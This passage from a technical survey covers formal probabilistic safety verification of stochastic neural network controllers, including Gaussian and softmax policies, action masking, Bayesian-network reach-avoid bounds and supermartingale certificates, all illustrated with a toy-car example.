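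If the system's equations are not fully known, the intervals can be computed from samples. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis* (2025) does this with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives a confidence interval for a probability from a count of successes. If none of 1,000 samples reaches a region, the 95% interval for that transition runs from 0 to about 0.0037. The model's guarantee requires all its intervals to be correct at once, so the allowed error must be divided among them. With 10,000 intervals and a total error allowance of 1%, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only one in a million, and the same 1,000 samples then give an upper limit of about 0.014. The resulting guarantee is called probably approximately correct, meaning that the bound holds only with a stated confidence.

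There is less research on neural policies themselves. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines verification with a form of training in which the network learns on cells of the state space instead of individual states. If the policy gives every state in a cell the same action probabilities, the interval for each action's probability shrinks to a single number and the verifier no longer needs softmax bounds. However, such a policy cannot react to differences within a cell.

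Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, verify deterministic policies in random environments without a time limit. They define each region by which linear conditions from a list hold there. If the model's failure probability exceeds the allowed threshold, the program checks whether the real system can reproduce the failing runs and adds conditions to rule out those it can't. Repeating this for different thresholds gives both lower and upper bounds, so an engineer can see how loose the result is. Bacci and Parker had named lower bounds as future work in 2020.

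With a softmax policy, the probability of failing at some point is often 1 if there is no time limit, so no tool could prove a smaller upper bound. On the toy car's road the scores are bounded, so each move has at least some fixed positive probability. From any position, the car can therefore fail by moving towards the nearer edge three times in a row, with at least some fixed positive probability. By the argument about blocks of steps, it eventually fails with probability 1.

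## Gaussian actions: what to do with unbounded support

A Gaussian policy computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) from the current state and applies the command

u = μ(x) + σ(x)·z

where z is a new draw from the standard normal distribution at every step. Because z can take any value, so can u, and the loop can reach every state that some command could cause. If nothing limits the toy car's movement, a single draw can put it any distance from its lane. As with a softmax policy, the set of reachable states therefore does not depend on how well the network was trained. And if the chance of an unsafe draw stays above a fixed positive number, failure is certain over an infinite horizon.

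A verifier can cut off the Gaussian's tails and count their probability as failure, or keep the full Gaussian and calculate with its density. Alternatively, a designer can clip the actions or choose a distribution with bounded support.

### Cutting off the tails

If the designer accepts a failure probability of δ over N steps and the policy sends m commands per step, the verifier chooses k so that a normal draw lands more than k standard deviations from its mean with probability δ/(N·m). It treats each command as an unknown value between μ(x) − kσ(x) and μ(x) + kσ(x) and computes the tube of reachable states. If the tube avoids the unsafe set, the loop fails within N steps with probability at most δ from any state in the tube's initial set.

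The proof uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. A run can leave the tube only if at least one of the N·m draws lands outside its interval, and the probability of this is at most N·m·δ/(N·m) = δ. The draws need not be independent.

For example, a budget of 0.001 over 100 steps with one command allows 10⁻⁵ per draw, which gives k = 4.42. Because Gaussian tails fall so fast, k grows slowly, to 4.79 if there are six commands instead of one, or 4.89 if there are 1,000 steps instead of 100. Even a budget of 10⁻⁸, the order of magnitude that Zeng and colleagues cite, needs only k = 6.47 for 100 steps and one command.

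The drawback is a wide tube. Suppose the toy car's policy is u = −0.5x + σz, so that x' = 0.5x + σz, and the car starts in the centre of the lane. Each step halves the car's existing deviation and adds at most 4.42σ, so the tube's half-width approaches 8.83σ.

| σ (metres) | Largest allowed noise per step | Half-width of the tube |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
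| 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.77 |

The unsafe region begins at 1.5 metres, so the proof fails once σ exceeds 0.17. At σ = 0.2 the true probability of failure within 100 steps is still below 10⁻⁸. The tube is much too wide because it allows every draw to fall 4.42σ from the mean in the same direction.

In this linear loop the position is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of at most 1.155σ. Applying the union bound to the positions instead of the draws proves the same 0.001 bound for σ up to 0.29. A neural network generally makes the loop nonlinear, so this method no longer applies. The tube is even looser when the loop doesn't pull the car back. With x' = x + σz, the tube's half-width after 100 steps is 442σ, while the position's standard deviation is 10σ.

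### Clipping at the actuator limits

Real actuators have limits, and clipping replaces any command beyond a limit with the limit. Suppose the car can move at most 0.5 metres per step. At x = 1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the policy draws a command below −0.5 half the time, and clipping makes the car move exactly 0.5 metres left. The car moves exactly 0.5 metres right, into the unsafe region, with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The clipped distribution has an atom, a single value with positive probability, at each limit.

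The reachable set is now bounded, but it still contains every action the actuators can produce, so a proof that covers the whole set fails for the toy car, as it did with the softmax policy. Clipping is more useful when combined with tail cutting. At x = 1, the 4.42σ interval runs from −1.38 to 0.38, and clipping raises the lower end to −0.5.

With the atoms, the action distribution no longer has an ordinary density, so a verifier has to add their probabilities separately. If an atom lies on a cell boundary, a small numerical error can put it in the wrong cell. Training can suffer too. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) points out that projecting actions onto a permitted set can produce zero gradients, because several actions outside the set may map to the same action.

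### Bounded distributions and safe action sets

A designer can avoid atoms by choosing a distribution with bounded support:

- A squashed Gaussian applies the command 0.5·tanh(μ + σz), which always lies strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.
- A Beta distribution has a density proportional to t^(α−1)·(1−t)^(β−1) for t between 0 and 1, which the designer rescales to the actuator's range.
- A truncated Gaussian cuts the Gaussian off at two limits l and h, as rejection does to a weight posterior, and divides the density by Z = Φ((h−μ)/σ) − Φ((l−μ)/σ), the probability that the original Gaussian gave to that range. Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

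If the bounds are only the actuator limits, the reachable set is the same as under clipping, except perhaps for its endpoints. To prove more, the designer has to make the bounds depend on the state. For example, if the car must stay within 1.4 metres of the centre and there is no wind, the safe moves at x = 1 run from −0.5 to 0.4. A policy that samples only from the safe moves in each state is surely safe over an infinite horizon, no matter how it was trained.

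In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to systems with bounded disturbances. They start from a set of states in which some action always keeps the system inside the set, whatever the disturbance. At each state, they use an optimiser to look for the largest zonotope (the image of a cube under a linear map, plus a shift) of actions that all keep the next state in the set. They confine the policy to this zonotope with one of three masks. The ray mask shrinks each sampled action towards the zonotope's centre. The generator mask lets the policy choose a point in the cube and maps it into the zonotope. The distributional mask truncates the policy's density to the zonotope.

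The ray mask guarantees a safe action only if the raw sample lies in the original action box, and the generator mask only if it lies in the cube. A Gaussian sample can fall outside both. The paper's formula for the generator mask's density is an ordinary Gaussian, which gives positive probability to actions outside the zonotope. Guaranteeing safety therefore requires another step, such as clipping the raw sample, after which the formula no longer describes the policy exactly.

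The experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm. In a navigation task with one obstacle, the mean return after training was −71 for ordinary PPO, −20 for the ray mask, −14 for the distributional mask and 19 for the generator mask. On a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, ordinary PPO did not learn a useful policy and scored −1.00, while the masks scored between −0.63 and −0.68. PPO with each unsafe action replaced by a random safe one also scored −0.68, so the benefit on this task may come mostly from the safe action sets rather than the form of the mask.

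Computing the sets slows training. Training on the navigation task took 0.045 hours without masks and 0.7 to 1.6 hours with them. For a walking robot with six commands, where the permitted set was a limit on power and not a safety condition, the distributional mask would have needed about 60 hours instead of 0.35. This mask draws samples by a random walk inside the set, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of commands.

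Truncation also changes what the training algorithm should compute. PPO needs the gradient of the log-density, which for a truncated policy is

∇ log π(a|x) − ∇ log Z

In 2024 Stolz and colleagues left out the second term because they could not compute it for zonotopes. The omission can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the safe moves run from −0.5 to 0.4 and the network outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The truncated distribution has a mean of about 0.343. If a sampled move of 0.38 does better than average, training should raise the network's mean, and the correct gradient is about +0.9. Without the second term, the gradient is −15.5, so training lowers the mean instead.

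The 2025 paper restores the missing term. For boxes of actions, Z is a product of one-dimensional terms and the formula is exact. For other convex sets, Stolz and colleagues approximate Z with a box inside the set, a box around it, or a weighted average of the two. They compared the variants on two navigation tasks and a quadrotor, with ten training runs per algorithm. Policies trained without the term failed to learn either navigation task, while those trained with its exact or approximate value learned the two-dimensional one well. The quadrotor results were less uniform, and with PPO and general convex sets, leaving the term out did slightly better than the approximations.

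Their sampler first draws up to 100 times from the untruncated Gaussian and switches to the random walk if no draw is in the set. The walk only approximates the truncated distribution, but it never leaves the set, so the approximation doesn't affect safety.

A designer can also add a mask only at deployment, but this changes the policy. At x = 1, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, only half of the Gaussian's probability falls on safe moves, so the deployed car may behave differently from the trained one. Masking alone also does not guarantee that the controller completes its task.

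### Integrating the density

A verifier can also use the whole Gaussian. If the next position is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, it lands between a and b with probability

Φ((b − m)/s) − Φ((a − m)/s)

When the noise is independent across state variables and the target is a box, the probability of landing in the target is the product of the probabilities for each variable. The verifier divides the state space into cells, uses bound propagation to find ranges for m and s over each starting cell, and converts these ranges into an interval for the probability of landing in each target cell. These intervals define an IMDP, and value iteration on it computes a certified bound on the failure probability.

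The interval's ends are easy to find. For a fixed s, the probability is highest when m is as close as possible to the middle of the target and lowest when m is as far from it as possible. If m lies in the target, a larger s lowers the probability. If m lies outside, at distances A and B from the near and far edges, the probability rises with s until s² = (B² − A²)/(2·ln(B/A)) and then falls. Computing an upper bound therefore requires checking this value, if it lies within the range of s, as well as the range's two ends.

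Suppose the toy car starts between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from the centre and the policy's mean is −0.5x, so m lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The table compares a constant standard deviation with one that the network can vary.

| Next position | s = 0.2 | s between 0.1 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.341 to 0.383 | 0.191 to 0.683 |
| 1.5 or more | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | practically 0 to 0.012 |

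Some of this extra width is real, because the policy is noisier in some states than in others. The rest arises because the intervals treat m and s as unrelated. If the network's standard deviation is 1 − 0.75x, it falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as the car moves from x = 0.8 to x = 1.2. The true worst case is then 0.0030, at x = 0.8, but the bound is 0.012 because it combines the standard deviation at x = 0.8 with the mean at x = 1.2. Splitting the cell into four lowers the bound to 0.0043.

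The formula needs a Gaussian next state, which a nonlinear system generally does not produce. Gracia and Lahijanian use a more general bound that requires only reachable sets. They divide the noise into pieces of known probability. The lower bound adds up the probabilities of the pieces for which every next state lies in the target, and the upper bound adds up those for which some next state might. The noise in a Gaussian policy is z, which has the same distribution in every state, so their set-valued models fit it, though they do not fit a softmax policy directly. A varying σ(x) still loosens the bounds because it widens the reachable sets. For z between 2 and 3, the term σz lies between 0.4 and 0.6 if σ is 0.2, but between 0.2 and 1.2 if σ can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4.

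The number of cells limits how far this method scales, as it does for other methods that divide up the state space. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025), the best algorithms build either small finite models slowly or large ones quickly.

Some recent methods start from a distribution over initial states and follow it through time. In *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification*, Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues (2024) divide the state space at each step and let one representative state stand for each region. With Gaussian noise, the approximate next distribution is a mixture of Gaussians. They bound its error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means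 a distance d apart, the total variation is erf(d/(2√2·σ)). The error at each step is at most the average of the largest total variation in each region, weighted by the region's probability, and the errors add up over time.

With σ = 0.2 and d = 0.1, one step adds about 0.2 to the error. To keep the total error below 0.001 over 100 steps, the toy car with mean −0.5x would need cells about 0.02 millimetres wide, so covering the safe part of the road would take 150,000 cells.

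In the experiments, the error bound for a model car with a three-dimensional state was 0.028 after one step and 0.198 after five. For a two-dimensional linear system, the method bounded the probability of being in an unsafe region at each of ten steps. The bound was 42.1% at the sixth step, compared with 38.0% in simulation, and 6.2% at the tenth, compared with zero. Each bound covers a single step. Adding them to bound the probability of ever entering the region gives 115%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

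The closed formula for the error also requires the standard deviation to be the same in every state. When it varies, Figueiredo and colleagues suggest a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, this bound is 0.25, while the true total variation is 0.19.

In *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025) replace total variation with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They prove that their error bound stays finite over an infinite horizon if every step of the system brings states closer together. For a neural network model of a pendulum, the error radius after 20 steps was between 0.355 and 0.554, depending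 on how finely they approximated the distribution.

A small Wasserstein distance does not by itself bound the probability of an unsafe event. To get a bound, a verifier can widen the unsafe set by a margin r, compute the probability of the widened set under the approximate distribution, and add (θ/r)², where θ is the error radius. With θ = 0.355, the added term is 0.01 at a margin of 3.55 and 0.001 at a margin of about 11. The method is therefore better suited to showing where the average state lies than to certifying small failure probabilities.

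The method of Adams and colleagues also assumes that the noise is added to the next state. *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) bounds the error of passing a distribution through a general nonlinear function, with tests on systems of up to ten dimensions. The bound could in principle cover a Gaussian policy if the function takes both the state and z as inputs. The published experiments of Figueiredo and colleagues and Adams and colleagues concern system noise whose variance does not depend on the state, and they do not verify a trained policy that outputs its own variance.

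## Bounding reach-avoid probability under weight uncertainty and noise

The methods described so far deal with one kind of randomness at a time. Safe weight sets assume a system without noise, and the bounds for softmax and Gaussian policies assume fixed weights. If the weights are uncertain and the system is noisy, a verifier has to account for both in one probability. Wicker and colleagues bound the reach-avoid probability in this setting, and *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* extends their method. In both papers the BNN is the learned model of the system, and the controller is a separate, deterministic function of the state and the time step, so the method needs some changes before it applies to a BNN controller.

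### One kernel for weights and noise

Each step of the model follows x' = f_w(x, u) + v, where f_w is the network with weights w and v is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the n state variables. The probability that the next state lands in a set A is

T(A | x, u) = ∫ ( ∫_A N(x' | f_w(x, u), σ²I) dx' ) p(w | D) dw

The inner integral is the probability of landing in A for one fixed weight vector, where only the noise is random. The outer integral averages this over the weight posterior.

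The formula assumes that the noise is independent of the weights within a step. A verifier could drop this assumption and get only a slightly looser bound. If the weights are good with probability 0.95 and the noise is small with probability 0.99, both hold with probability 0.9405 under independence, and with probability at least 0.94 however the two are related. Independence between steps matters much more, because the recursion below relies on the model drawing new weights and noise at every step.

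### The backward recursion

Let V_k(x) be the probability of reaching the goal set G by step N without first leaving the safe set S, starting from state x at step k. Wicker and colleagues compute it backwards from the last step:

V_N(x) = 1_G(x)

V_k(x) = 1_G(x) + 1_S(x) · ∫ V_{k+1}(x') p(x' | x, π_k(x), D) dx'

Here 1_G(x) is 1 if x is in the goal and 0 otherwise, 1_S is the same function for the safe set, and p is the density of T. The value is 1 in the goal and 0 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere it is the average value of the next state.

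The integral has no closed form, so Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into cells and compute a lower bound K_k(q) for each cell q:

K_N(q) = 1_G(q)

K_k(q) = 1_G(q) + 1_S(q) · Σᵢ vᵢ₋₁ · R(q, k, π, i)

R(q, k, π, i) = ηⁿ · ∫_{Hᵢ} p(w | D) dw

The thresholds 0 = v₀ < v₁ < … = 1 divide the possible values into intervals and are unrelated to the noise v. The set Hᵢ contains the weight vectors that lead from every state in q to cells with values between vᵢ₋₁ and vᵢ, for any noise between −ε and ε in each state variable. The integral over Hᵢ is the posterior mass of those weights, and the bound multiplies this mass by vᵢ₋₁, the lowest value in the interval. The factor ηⁿ is the probability that the noise stays within ±ε in all n variables, where ε is chosen so that the noise in each variable does so with probability η. Both papers use η = 0.99, which makes ε about 2.58σ.

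Suppose a learned model of the toy car is x' = x + w·u + v, where w, the strength of the car's response to a command, has a normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The noise v has a standard deviation of 0.02 metres, so it stays within ε ≈ 0.05 metres with probability 0.99. The car is between 1.0 and 1.1 metres from the centre, the controller commands −0.5, and every cell between 0.3 and 0.8 metres has a value of at least 0.9 at the next step. For w between 0.8 and 1.2, the car then lands between 0.35 and 0.75 metres. This interval of weights has posterior mass 0.954, so the bound for the cell is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.954, or about 0.85. The same argument works for every w between about 0.70 and 1.30, which raises the bound to about 0.89.

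The bound is valid because each approximation can only lower the computed probability. The recursion counts runs in which the noise exceeds ε as failures, and does the same for weights outside all the sets Hᵢ. For smaller noise, it uses the lowest value that the noise could lead to instead of the average.

### Finding the weights

Nobody can compute Hᵢ exactly for a realistic network, so the program again builds boxes around sampled weight vectors. It then uses bound propagation to find where the networks in each box could send the cell. If the controller is itself a neural network, the program first bounds its commands over the cell. It accepts a box if every cell the next state could reach has a value of at least a threshold v₁. The new bound is the product of v₁, the noise factor and the mass of the accepted boxes.

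A higher threshold multiplies the accepted mass by a larger number, but fewer boxes pass. If boxes with a total mass of 0.7 pass at a threshold of 0.9, the product is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If boxes with a total mass of 0.95 pass at 0.8, it is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. Wicker and colleagues set the threshold to the highest value among the cells near q, but any other choice would also give a valid bound. One could also avoid the threshold by multiplying the mass of each box by the lowest value that the box could lead to, then adding the results. For the same disjoint boxes, this sum is never smaller than the product.

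When Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is used to approximate the posterior, the extended version uses the sampled weight vectors directly. With 500 samples, each has probability mass 1/500 and needs no box around it. The certificate then covers the 500 sampled networks, not the posterior they approximate.

### Choosing the controller that maximises the bound

Because the recursion works backwards, the program can choose the controller's actions as it goes. At each step and for each cell, it tries a list of possible actions and keeps the one that gives the highest bound. Wicker and colleagues call the policy that maximises the bound "maximally certified".

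Their theorem on this contains a misprint. It multiplies R by vᵢ, the upper end of the interval, but the recursion uses vᵢ₋₁, the lower end. With two intervals that meet at 0.8, a weight vector that leads straight to an unsafe state would count as 0.8 instead of 0, so the result would no longer be a lower bound. The algorithm for certifying a policy uses the lower end, which is correct.

The best action usually depends on the time step, because a controller with three steps left may have to take a risk that it could avoid with thirty left. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) considers a related problem, in which policies must meet a required level of safety. It proves that the best time-varying policy can have a higher probability of reaching the goal than any stationary policy, by a margin arbitrarily close to 1.

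A table with an action for every cell and time step becomes impractical when there are many state variables or commands. The extended version therefore also trains a neural controller for each step, with a loss meant to steer towards cells with high values and away from cells with low ones. The loss is printed with its signs reversed, so minimising it as written would do the opposite. The program certifies each controller after training, so a badly trained one would get a low but still valid bound.

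### Certified and simulated probabilities

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a sliding puck, a simple car and a hovercraft. They compared the average certified bound with the share of 100 simulated runs that reached the goal safely, using starting states close to the goal. The simulations ran on the BNN model, so neither number measures the real system.

| Task | Simulated, learned controller | Certified, learned controller | Simulated, maximised bound | Certified, maximised bound |
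|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, open space | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Car, zigzag course | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft, open space | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

Maximising the bound made the puck more reliable by correcting the learned controller, which had not pushed it hard enough in one direction. The car and the hovercraft already succeeded in all 100 simulated runs, so their higher bounds mostly reflect controllers that are easier to verify.

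In another task, an obstacle stands between the puck and its goal. Simulated runs starting directly behind the obstacle reached the goal safely even though the certified bound there was zero, so a bound of zero does not mean that a state is dangerous.

The extended version tests a puck with four state variables on three obstacle layouts. Each table cell lists the number for the learned controller first, then the number for the controller that maximises the bound. The last row repeats the first layout with a posterior from variational inference instead of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

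| Layout | Simulated success | Average bound over all states | Share of states with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 0.789 → 0.94 | 0.212 → 0.789 | 0.639 → 0.808 |
| Three obstacles | 0.805 → 0.94 | 0.192 → 0.597 | 0.484 → 0.624 |
| Zigzag | 0.815 → 1.00 | 0.189 → 0.710 | 0.193 → 0.910 |
| One obstacle, variational inference | 0.832 → 1.00 | 0.399 → 0.762 | 0.696 → 0.851 |

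The average bound rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, although the paper's introduction reports a gain of eight to nine times on one benchmark. The simulated runs start from a chosen initial state, while the certified bound is averaged over all states, including some from which the goal may be out of reach. The gap between the simulated and certified columns therefore does not measure how loose the bound is.

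With the learned controller, variational inference gave an average bound 1.88 times as high as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, but this doesn't mean that the system was safer. The variational posterior showed five to ten times less uncertainty about the model, and variational inference is known to underestimate uncertainty. A narrow posterior puts more of its mass inside any given set of weights, so an overconfident model can get a higher bound than a well-calibrated one. Maximising the bound under an overconfident model can also favour actions whose risk the model underestimates.

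The quality of the fit also affects the certified probabilities. After ten passes through the training data, the variational model made large errors when predicting ten steps ahead. After 250 passes, its predictions were close to the true motion, and the probabilities improved.

The effect of network size is harder to separate from that of verification effort. With 12 units per layer, the average bound was 0.811 for one hidden layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. Sampling more weights for the three-layer network raised its bound to 0.867 and made certification take 1.5 times as long. Much of the decrease with depth was therefore due to the small sample of weights.

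Certifying a policy over 50 steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and finding the best actions took about eight hours. Training the first policy and the BNN took ten minutes. The policy table for the first two layouts has 30,625 cells (35 × 35 × 5 × 5). If the certification used the same grid, the program evaluated about 1.5 million combinations of cell and time step, at a little over one core-second each.

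### Why the bound loosens

The bound gets looser as a run needs more steps to reach the goal, because every step multiplies the bound by the noise factor and by the mass of the accepted weights. With four state variables and η = 0.99, the noise factor is 0.99⁴, or 0.961. The bound for a cell 25 steps from the goal can be at most 0.37, even if the weights are known exactly. If the accepted weights also have a mass of 0.98 at each step, the limit falls to 0.22. A longer horizon cannot lower the true reach-avoid probability, since it only gives a run more time to reach the goal.

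A larger η would avoid most of this loss. With η = 0.99999, the noise factor over 25 steps is 0.999. However, the noise range widens from 2.58σ to 4.42σ, so the next state may fall in more cells, and the recursion uses the lowest value among them.

The published averages are surprisingly high for a noise factor of 0.961. For the layout with one obstacle, the average bound is 0.789 over all states and the certified share is 0.808, so the certified states, those with a bound above zero, average about 0.976. Under the printed formula with η = 0.99, no cell outside the goal can have a bound above 0.961. These averages are possible only if about 40% of the certified states are in the goal, or if the program handled the noise differently.

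Using cells causes further losses because the program tracks only which cell the state is in. Bound propagation then encloses the next states in a box that usually contains some states no run can reach, and if one corner of that box touches an unsafe cell, the program rejects the weights. Smaller cells reduce the loss, but their number grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in Zeng and colleagues' method. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that methods based on interval Markov chains also need very fine partitions to give accurate safety bounds.

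Results for larger systems avoid this growth by covering a single step. Wicker and colleagues report a certificate for a simulated car robot with 25 dimensions, but it bounds only the probability that the next action does not move the robot away from its goal. The extended version reports a one-step bound of about 0.5 for a puck generalised to 48 dimensions. If all 48 are state variables and η is 0.99, the noise factor alone limits this bound to at most 0.62.

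### When the controller is the Bayesian network

When the system model is known and the BNN is the controller, the dynamics are x' = f(x, π_w(x)) + v. If the controller redraws its weights at every step, independently of the noise, the kernel has the same form as before, with f(x, π_w(x)) in place of f_w(x, π_k(x)) and the controller's weight posterior q in place of p(w | D). The recursion and its proof then apply unchanged. The program still searches for boxes of weights that lead from one cell to cells with known values, but it propagates the boxes through the controller and then through f. If the controller rejects weights outside a safe set, q is the truncated posterior.

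Propagating the command separately from the state makes the bounds looser. Suppose the toy car's controller is u = −w·x, with w between 0.4 and 0.6 and x between 0.8 and 1.2. The command then lies between −0.72 and −0.32. Adding the ranges of x and u gives a next position between 0.08 and 0.88, but the true range of (1 − w)·x is 0.32 to 0.72. A verifier that carries linear bounds in x and w through the whole loop could preserve more of the dependence between the command and the state.

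The recursion is not valid for a controller that draws its weights once per run. Suppose a run has to cross two cells to reach the goal, and one half of the posterior handles only the first cell and the other half handles only the second. The recursion gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is correct if the weights are redrawn between cells. But no weight vector handles both cells, so the probability with a single draw is zero. If the same half handled both cells, the recursion would still give 0.25, but the probability with a single draw would be 0.5.

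For a single draw, the verifier has to keep the weights in one box for the whole run and average only at the end. For each box Bⱼ, it computes

Kʲ_N(q) = 1_G(q)

Kʲ_k(q) = 1_G(q) + 1_S(q) · ηⁿ · min Kʲ_{k+1}(q')

where the minimum covers every cell q' that the loop can reach from q with weights in Bⱼ and noise within ±ε. The formula contains no posterior mass, because the weights are only assumed to lie in the box. If q₀ is the starting cell and the boxes do not overlap, then

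Pr[reach-avoid] ≥ Σⱼ q(Bⱼ) · Kʲ₀(q₀)

The proof splits the integral over the weights into boxes and replaces the success probability in each box with its lower bound. If two boxes have masses of 0.6 and 0.3, with bounds of 0.99 and 0.95, the reach-avoid probability is at least 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.879. The remaining weights have a mass of 0.1 and count as failures. Even if they were all certain to succeed, covering them would raise the bound only to 0.979.

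The averaging bound doesn't hold for a controller that redraws its weights at every step, because such a controller can switch between boxes. Within one box, however, each Kʲ takes the worst weights at every step, so it allows the weights to change between steps. This makes the bound looser than necessary for a controller that draws its weights once. Splitting a box into smaller ones tightens the bound, but splitting the ranges of more than a few weights produces far too many boxes.

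For the same number of boxes, this recursion otherwise needs about as many bound propagations as the original, because both evaluate every box for every cell and time step. With 500 samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, each box is a single point, and the bound is the average of 500 bounds for deterministic controllers in a noisy system.

The averaging bound also works when the BNN is the model and its error is constant, as with the car whose wheels are badly aligned.

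### Random controllers in noisy environments

The safe weight sets of Lechner et al. and Zeng et al. do not cover noisy environments. For noisy systems with deterministic controllers, Lechner's group used supermartingale certificates, each a single function of the state rather than a table of cell values. Other researchers have developed components that could be used to verify a BNN controller in a noisy system, but none of the works below covers that case.

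*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) verifies a fixed network in a system with random dynamics. A neural network verifier finds the actions the controller might take in each region, and the method then builds a Markov decision process with these actions and computes a probability of safety. For a BNN controller, the verifier could instead find every action that any network in a box of weights might take. This would give a bound for that box, which the verifier could then average with the bounds for other boxes.

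The noise distribution may also be unknown. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) handles this case with an IMDP. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* estimates its intervals from samples and reports that its reach-avoid probabilities fall noticeably when it uses fewer samples. In the recursion for weights and noise, an engineer could estimate ηⁿ from recorded disturbances, but the reach-avoid bound would then hold only with a stated confidence.

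*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls any bounded function of the state that lower-bounds a fixed policy's reach-avoid probability a reach-avoid probability certificate. K₀ is such a certificate, constant on each cell. The paper also gives conditions, similar to the backward recursion, under which other functions are certificates. One of these conditions is designed for learning a certificate when the system's equations are unknown.

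## Supermartingale certificates for controller noise and environmental noise together

The backward recursion needs a value for every cell at every time step, and its bound gets looser with each step. A supermartingale certificate replaces the table of values with a single function of the state, V, and covers an unlimited time horizon. Abate notes that such certificates avoid building a finite model, which tends to become extremely large. The verifier still has to check V over the whole state space, usually on a grid, but it no longer needs the transition probabilities between cells.

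### Four conditions on one function

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. Let p be the probability to prove and x' the next state. V is a continuous function that satisfies four conditions:

- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1−p) at every unsafe state.
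- For some ε > 0, E[V(x')] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1−p).

E averages over the noise in one step. If such a V exists, the reach-avoid probability is at least p from every starting state.

The proof follows a run until it enters the goal or V reaches 1/(1−p). Until then, V falls by at least ε per step on average. V starts at 1 or less and cannot go below zero, so the run stops after at most 1/ε steps on average, and therefore stops with probability 1. Because V never grows on average, the probability that it ever reaches 1/(1−p) is at most 1−p by Ville's inequality, which also bounded the growth example with random weights. All other runs enter the goal without meeting an unsafe state, because V is at least 1/(1−p) in every unsafe state.

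This argument works even with Gaussian noise because the certificate covers a run only until it enters the goal. A loop with such noise would be certain to leave a bounded safe set if it ran forever.

Suppose the toy car starts within 1 metre of the centre and its goal is to get within 0.5 metres. The policy is u = −0.5x + 0.2z, where z is a standard normal draw, and the wind has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The next position has mean 0.5x and variance 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The table covers V = |x|ⁿ for four values of n. Only the state at 0.5 metres needs checking, because if V falls on average there, it also falls on average at every state further out.

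| V | V at 1.5 m (unsafe) | V at 0.5 m | Average V one step later | Proven probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2.25 | 0.250 | 0.113 | 0.556 |
| x⁴ | 5.06 | 0.063 | 0.030 | 0.802 |
| x⁶ | 11.4 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.912 |
| x⁸ | 25.6 | 0.0039 | 0.0063 | none |

A steeper V proves a higher probability, but it also gives more weight to rare large deviations, and with V = x⁸ the average value of V rises. The true probability of failure from 1 metre is about 4 in a million, so all these bounds are loose.

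### Training the certificate

Žikelić and colleagues represent both the policy and V as neural networks and train them in a loop, much as Lechner and colleagues searched for an invariant. The learner first trains the policy with PPO and then penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states. A verifier uses interval bounds to check the conditions on starting and unsafe states. For the expected decrease, it checks a stricter inequality at the points of a grid:

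E[V(x')] < V(x) − τ·K, with K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1)

Here τ is the grid spacing, and L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of V, the system and the policy. K bounds how fast E[V(x')] − V(x) can change between grid points, so if the check passes at every grid point, the condition holds everywhere. If a point fails, the learner trains on it and the verifier refines the grid.

The experiments covered three tasks with environmental noise and a deterministic policy, with a limit of three hours per task. The highest certified probabilities were 93.3% for a linear system with two state variables, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for collision avoidance. The baseline derived a safety bound from an earlier certificate by Lechner's group, which by itself proves only that a run reaches the goal. It certified 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

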